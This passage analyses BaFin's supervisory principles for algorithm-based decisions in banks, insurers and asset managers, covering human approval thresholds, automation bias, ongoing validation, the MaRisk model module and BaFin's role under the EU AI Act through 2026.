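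BaFin gives little reason for rejecting routine approval, but one problem with it is lack of time. An employee who had to sign off all of Bank B's 2,000 daily decisions in eight hours would have about 14 seconds for each, hardly enough to read an application. The bank would therefore pay for a check that almost never changed a result. It might also trust its model too much because a person had approved every decision.

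People may follow a machine's advice too readily even when they do more than sign off on its decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this tendency, known as automation bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission. Because the participants made the decisions themselves, the result also casts doubt on more active forms of oversight. A bank that wants to prevent discrimination has to test the model as well as have people oversee it.

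BaFin's example of effective involvement is sanctions screening, in which a bank compares payment and customer data with sanctions and embargo lists. Previously, two compliance employees checked the data independently, and a third stepped in if they disagreed. An algorithm now replaces one of the first two, and the other two employees keep their roles. The bank can use the time saved to examine cases where the algorithm and the second employee disagree.

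This works because the second employee checks the data and not the algorithm's answer. Suppose the algorithm and the employee each miss 2% of the payments that should be stopped. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4 of every 10,000 such payments. If the employee sees the algorithm's answer first and always agrees with it, the bank misses 200. Separate checks can still miss the same payment, for example if both use an outdated sanctions list. The arrangement is also expensive, because a person still has to check every payment.

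### Three thresholds

A firm can save more work by having people check only the unusual results. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied automated lending, found that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. Under BaFin's principle on in-depth approval and feedback, a firm defines in advance which situations need closer approval. BaFin suggests a procedure with three thresholds based on how far an algorithm's result differs from the applicable standard.

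In an example with invented numbers, a lender's established method gives a default probability of 3% for one type of loan. The lender compares the algorithm's estimate with this benchmark and sets thresholds at gaps of 2, 5 and 10 percentage points.

| Algorithm's estimate | Gap from 3% | Highest threshold crossed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 point | None | The system approves the result automatically |
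| 6% | 3 points | First (2 points) | An employee has to approve the result |
| 10% | 7 points | Second (5 points) | An employee checks the input data before approving the result |
| 15% | 12 points | Third (10 points) | The process stops and the lender revalidates the model |

The lender is approving only the estimate here, not the loan, so an employee who accepts the 6% may still refuse the applicant or charge a higher rate. At 10%, the check of the input data may reveal a typing error, such as an income of €400 instead of €4,000. At 15%, the lender withholds approval until it has examined the model and, if necessary, changed the result. It may have to recalibrate the model or choose a new one. The lender uses what it learns in further development, so the results should improve over time.

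The thresholds measure how far the algorithm's results differ from those of the established method, not whether they are wrong. The lender presumably bought the algorithm to detect risks that the established method misses, and in those cases a large difference is a good sign. If both methods are wrong in the same way, the thresholds trigger no alarm.

The thresholds in the example also work poorly when the algorithm underestimates risk. The benchmark is 3% and a default probability cannot fall below zero, so an estimate can never be more than 3 points too low. If the algorithm wrongly rates a poor risk at 0.1%, the gap is 2.9 points and an employee only has to approve the result, although this is the error most likely to cost the lender money. The lender could avoid this by comparing the estimate with the benchmark as a ratio, since 0.1% is a thirtieth of 3%. BaFin leaves the choice of measure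 to the firm.

It also doesn't specify whether one extreme result should halt the whole process. If one in 1,000 results crossed the third threshold, Bank B would have to stop its lending twice a day. A firm could instead stop only the individual application and apply the final threshold to a pattern of results. In an example from BankingHub, a fraud model's detection rate changes over time. The bank first looks for an explanation, such as a new procedure that has reduced fraud. If it finds none, it reviews the algorithm, data and parameters.

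In 2018 BaFin had pointed to a similar safeguard in the capital markets, where trading halts automatically when prices swing too far. It warned that badly calibrated halts could add to mistakes and problems.

### Contingency measures and ongoing validation

Customers still need decisions when a bank stops its algorithm, so BaFin asks firms to plan how business can continue if an algorithm-based process fails or has to undergo validation, at least where the process is critical. If Bank B's employees took over and needed 20 minutes per application, 2,000 applications a day would take them 667 hours, the work of more than 80 people. The bank would do better to keep its old scorecard ready for use, which means continuing to update and test it.

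Under the last principle, ongoing validation, the firm regularly checks whether the algorithm still works, measures discrepancies against set parameters and makes adjustments. This is particularly necessary when risks appear that nobody could have considered during development. When the firm introduces new algorithms, it should also examine how their risks interact and add up. BaFin would ideally like an internal or external audit of the whole procedure, which is weaker than its demand for an independent review of the first validation. Yet independence is at least as useful later, when the people who run a model have grown used to it.

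BaFin's fund management case illustrates ongoing validation. An asset manager uses one model to determine which shares a fund may consider, based on company fundamentals, analysts' opinions and past performance. The firm reviews this model regularly and adds or modifies metrics. A second model rates each share under several quantitative strategies. The portfolio manager buys the shares with the best ratings and reviews the portfolio every quarter.

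Besides buying the shares the model rates highest, the portfolio manager may adjust the factors or the weights of the strategies to soften short-term market effects. BaFin presents this as an example of in-depth approval and feedback. Buying the highest-rated shares without such adjustments would look much like routine approval. Suppose a share scores 80 on value and 40 on recent price gains. With equal weights, its rating is 60. If the manager reduces the weight of value to a quarter, the rating falls to 50 and the share may drop out of the fund.

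This gives the manager real influence, but the case includes no threshold for using it. A manager who changes the weights after every bad month makes validation harder, because the fund's returns reflect the manager's judgement as well as the model's output. The firm can separate the two effects by recording each change and calculating what the fund would have earned without it.

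## After publication: consultation, risk-management rules and the AI Act, July 2021 to December 2026

In July 2021, BaFin and the Bundesbank published *Maschinelles Lernen in Risikomodellen* ("Machine learning in risk models"), the joint paper that BaFin had announced along with its principles. They used it to consult banks and insurers on machine learning in two areas of supervision. Pillar 1 covers the internal models that calculate a firm's required capital and need approval, while Pillar 2 covers the firm's own risk management, where models need no approval. According to the Bundesbank's web page *Machine learning methods*, the paper builds on principles that the two authorities had already published. The paper leaves out consumer protection and ethics, so it does not develop the 2021 principles on discrimination.

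### What the industry objected to

BaFin and the Bundesbank saw little need for new rules, and most respondents to their questionnaire agreed. The banks objected more to how supervisors applied the existing rules. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, the joint body of the German banking associations, complained that examiners demanded more traceability and measurability than seemed warranted, and it wanted supervisors to accept models faster.

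In February 2022 BaFin and the Bundesbank published a summary of the responses, in which they noted the criticism and kept to the existing rules. This had little practical effect at the time, because firms hardly used machine learning in Pillar 1 models. They used it mainly to detect fraud and money laundering, analyse loans and set prices, and sometimes as a "challenger", a second model used to test the official one.

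The supervisors were prepared to accept a black box if its better predictions justified the loss of traceability, depending on how the bank used the model. Most respondents thought a firm should have to explain only the overall result, not every intermediate step. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft compared a complex model to clockwork, in which one can see which wheels touch but cannot easily understand the whole mechanism.

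The associations also doubted that methods like LIME could provide adequate explanations, because the models usually rely on correlations rather than causes. They considered such methods useful for exposing a bad model, such as a lending model that relied mainly on the weekday of the application. Other respondents' views ranged from believing that these methods solve the black-box problem to believing that they do not solve it at all. The supervisors called the methods promising but largely untested, and set no standard for them.

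The sharpest disagreement was about when retraining amounts to a model change, which may need new approval under Pillar 1. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft wanted only changes to the learning procedure to count, provided the bank had fully validated the procedure and constantly monitored the model's performance. The supervisors had argued that retraining can alter a machine-learning model's structure, such as the number of layers in a neural network, and that many small adjustments can add up to a different model.

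The supervisors had the better argument on this point. Suppose a bank has approval for a neural network in which income accounts for 60% of a borrower's risk estimate. The bank retrains it every month, and each time the share falls by three percentage points. After a year income accounts for 24%. By the associations' definition the bank has never changed its model, although the model now assesses borrowers quite differently from the one the supervisors approved. Monitoring might show that the estimates are still accurate without showing that the reasons behind them have changed.

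But they did not turn it into a rule. In February 2022 they concluded that the term "model change" needed a more precise definition, and they promised to discuss both this and explainability further. Their priority was to ensure that risk models could still be checked.

On 17 June 2021, two days after BaFin's paper, an expert group convened by EIOPA, the European insurance supervisor, published six AI principles for insurers. They cover proportionality, fairness, transparency and explainability, human oversight, data governance, and robustness. Like BaFin's principles, they are not binding, but they treat explainability as a principle in its own right.

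### How banks used algorithms in lending

In 2022 BaFin's experts examined banks' practices by analysing data on smaller German banks and questioning banking associations, IT providers and credit agencies. BaFin's *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023) reports that some banks had fully automated their decisions on instalment loans. For building loans, employees still checked the data and the value of the property, and company loans above a certain threshold required a second vote.

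Most of the automated systems used logistic regression or similarly established techniques, so Bank B's neural network, which was retrained every night, was far from typical. Much of this lending probably had only one of the three features that BaFin had aimed its principles at, which was automation.

BaFin found only a few rating procedures that discriminated, for example by gender, and reported that these had since been revised. Banks had also stopped using residence and origin as inputs. BaFin did not say how many procedures it had examined or how it had tested them. It conceded that income and assets still correlate with gender and origin, and pointed out that supervisory law requires banks to consider a borrower's finances.

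Banks did not tell customers when they used machine learning to process an application. Consumer organisations wanted more openness, and bodies that could explain decisions and handle complaints.

### The MaRisk module on models

In 2023 BaFin added a module on models, AT 4.3.5, to its minimum requirements for risk management (MaRisk), and the module explicitly covers artificial intelligence. It carries more weight than the 2021 principles because MaRisk sets out what section 25a of the Banking Act requires, and BaFin examines banks against it. The current version is in BaFin's *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (2026).

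| | 2021 principles | MaRisk module |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Banks, insurers, asset managers and others | Banks and some other financial institutions |
| Choice of model | Justify the choice and any added complexity | Justify the assumptions and assess suitability before use |
| Data | Have a data strategy and use representative data | Detect and correct weaknesses in data quality |
| Use of results | Involve employees and define cases for closer approval | Set rules for using results and, where relevant, overriding them |
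| Validation | Before use, at set intervals and after certain events, with an independent person or function involved in the first one | Regularly, including accuracy, stability and the effects of recalibration |
| Explainability | Implied by several duties | Required to a sufficient degree |
| Discrimination | Covered by a principle of its own | Not covered in this module |

The rule on overriding applies when an employee replaces a model's value, for example by lowering a default probability from 6% to 4% because the borrower has just won a large contract. The bank needs to decide beforehand how to handle such cases. Otherwise employees could change the value whenever it would prevent a loan they wanted to grant.

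The module counts a model as explainable if the bank can show how its inputs affect its outputs. Banks finally have a definition, but it is fairly lenient. Bank B could perhaps satisfy it by showing that higher debt generally raises its network's risk estimates. That would not tell the baker why the bank rejected this particular application, and in 2018 BaFin had expected banks to explain individual decisions. The requirement also varies with the model's complexity, its importance and the risks of using it.

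The module is narrower than the principles in another way, because it defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates. A language model that summarises loan files produces text, so it would seem to fall outside this definition even if the loan officer relied on the summary. The 2021 principles would cover this use.

Despite the module's similarities to the principles, there is better evidence that it originated in the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on automated lending. In the 2021 consultation, the supervisors asked whether those guidelines should also apply to other machine-learning methods under MaRisk, and the banks raised no objections. MaRisk lists the guidelines among those it implements. BaFin's 2023 article does not describe the module as the binding successor to the principles.

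### The ninth amendment of June 2026

On 30 June 2026 BaFin published the ninth amendment to MaRisk, which cut the text from about 120 pages to about 80. BaFin's comparison of the old and new versions shows that the module on models stayed almost word for word the same. Its number changed to AT 4.3.4 because BaFin dropped the module before it, on managing risk data.

MaRisk no longer applies to "significant institutions", the large banks, such as Deutsche Bank, that the European Central Bank supervises directly. These banks must follow the central bank's own expectations for their models. BaFin also introduced concessions for small banks, such as those on stress tests, but none in the module on models. A bank with assets of €800 million that buys a neural network for lending therefore still has to understand and validate it, though BaFin would expect less if the model played only a minor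 role.

### Guidance on discrimination and technology, 2024 and 2025

Shortly after the AI Act came into force in August 2024, BaFin warned financial firms about discrimination by AI. The legal news service Law360 reported that BaFin expected managers to introduce review processes, train staff where necessary and, in some cases, have people supervise the model. BaFin threatened "decisive action" against breaches of the law.

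BaFin also addressed indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. This legal term covers much of what the 2021 principles discuss under proxies. According to BaFin, generative AI can worsen the problem because its users know nothing about the data on which the developer trained it. A bank that rents a language model cannot check the training data for missing groups, as it can with its own loan records, so it can only test the model's results.

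In December 2025 BaFin published non-binding guidance on the technology risks of AI to help firms apply the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's rules on IT security in finance. An insurer can use it to plan for the failure of the cloud service that runs its claims model. The guidance excludes the model's method, data and validation, so it supplements the 2021 principles rather than replacing them. The insurer would still have to consult the principles on whether its training data represent all its customers.

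### BaFin's powers under the AI Act

Germany's law implementing the AI Act, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), made BaFin the market surveillance authority for AI systems directly connected with a regulated financial activity. BaFin therefore checks whether these systems comply with the AI Act. The law lists 25 categories of firms, including banks, insurers, fund managers, payment institutions and crypto service providers. The federal law gazette published it on 28 July 2026, and it came into force the next day.

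BaFin's responsibility under the AI Act extends to banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly, such as Deutsche Bank. BaFin is therefore responsible for AI in Deutsche Bank's lending, a month after it stopped applying MaRisk to the bank.

BaFin's role is limited to AI systems directly connected with a regulated activity. If a bank uses one AI system to assess borrowers and another to select job applicants, BaFin supervises the lending system. The recruitment system would normally fall to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which is responsible wherever the law does not name another authority. Two authorities could then interpret the same regulation for one bank.

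Insurance brokers and several other intermediaries licensed under trade law also remain outside BaFin's remit. Credit agencies do too, as they are not on the list. A great many German banks use scores from the credit agency Schufa. If such a score comes from an AI system, the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise the agency that produces it, and BaFin would supervise the bank that uses it. BaFin prefers to examine the whole process, which would require the two authorities to work together. The law obliges them to cooperate and allows them to exchange business secrets where strictly necessary.

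BaFin can inspect AI systems on site or remotely through a programming interface, whereas in 2018 it had only asked whether it should examine more than documents. A firm that challenges a BaFin order under the new law must comply in the meantime, because neither an objection nor a lawsuit suspends the order.

Customers gain a way to complain, as consumer organisations had wanted in 2023. Customers can write to the Bundesnetzagentur, which forwards complaints about financial AI to BaFin and tells the customer it has done so.

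BaFin began by checking compliance with bans on certain AI practices and with transparency duties, as well as firms' AI training for staff, according to a report by the dpa news agency in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Bafin überwacht KI-Einsatz in Banken und Versicherungen*. It plans spot checks of applications that many firms use at particularly important points. This focus fits the risk that worried BaFin in 2021, because a fault in a scoring system shared by 200 banks would affect far more people than a fault in one bank's own model.

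The AI Act reserves its highest fine, €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, whichever is more, for banned practices. Breaches of most duties for high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3%. The German law caps fines for some other breaches, such as failing to give a customer a required explanation, at €50,000. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million for inadequate human oversight of its lending model, but no more than €50,000 for refusing to explain a rejection.

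### High-risk duties from December 2027

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess the creditworthiness of individuals, or assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027.

Many of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems resemble the 2021 principles. Training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and developers must check for possible bias. The system needs technical documentation, automatic records of its operation, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. Banks and insurers can meet some of the quality management and monitoring requirements by following the governance rules that already apply to them. A bank that has worked with the principles since 2021 should have much of the material it needs to comply.

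The AI Act gives customers more rights. A person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the baker applied for the loan as an individual rather than through a company, Bank B would have to explain its refusal. Banks and insurers must also assess how these systems affect fundamental rights before using them. To help detect bias, the Act allows firms to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin under strict conditions, which the 2021 principles could not permit.

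BaFin's principles set a higher standard for independent checks than the AI Act does. Under the Act, the provider of a credit-scoring or insurance system assesses its compliance itself. BaFin still does not approve such systems in advance, but a provider needs its permission to test one under real conditions before launch. If BaFin does not answer within 30 days, the provider may go ahead with the test.

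The AI Act's high-risk list is also much narrower than the principles. BaFin illustrated its principles with a telematics tariff, company ratings, sanctions screening and share-picking models, none of which are on the list. For a motor insurer or a fund manager, the 2021 paper remains more specific than the Act on how to build and validate a model.

Even in consumer lending, the scope of the new duties depends on what counts as AI. The German law uses the AI Act's definition, while the 2021 principles do not depend on one. If logistic regression does not count as AI, many of the lending systems that BaFin found in 2022 will be exempt from the high-risk duties, regardless of how many customers they reject. A bank might even keep an older model for that reason, though it would gain much less by doing so under the 2021 principles.

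The German government must evaluate the new division of responsibilities by the end of January 2028. By then the high-risk duties will have applied for less than two months, so the government will have little evidence of how well BaFin enforces them. A second evaluation must follow by July 2029.

### Whether the 2021 principles still stand

It is unclear whether BaFin still regarded the principles as current in December 2026. Its undated topic page on AI still described and linked to them in August 2025, and BaFin is not known to have announced their withdrawal.

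If BaFin withdrew the 2021 paper, smaller banks would still have the MaRisk module, which covers many of the same topics but not discrimination. Insurers and fund management companies would lose more, because MaRisk does not apply to them and the December 2025 guidance leaves out the questions of method, data and validation that take up most of the paper.
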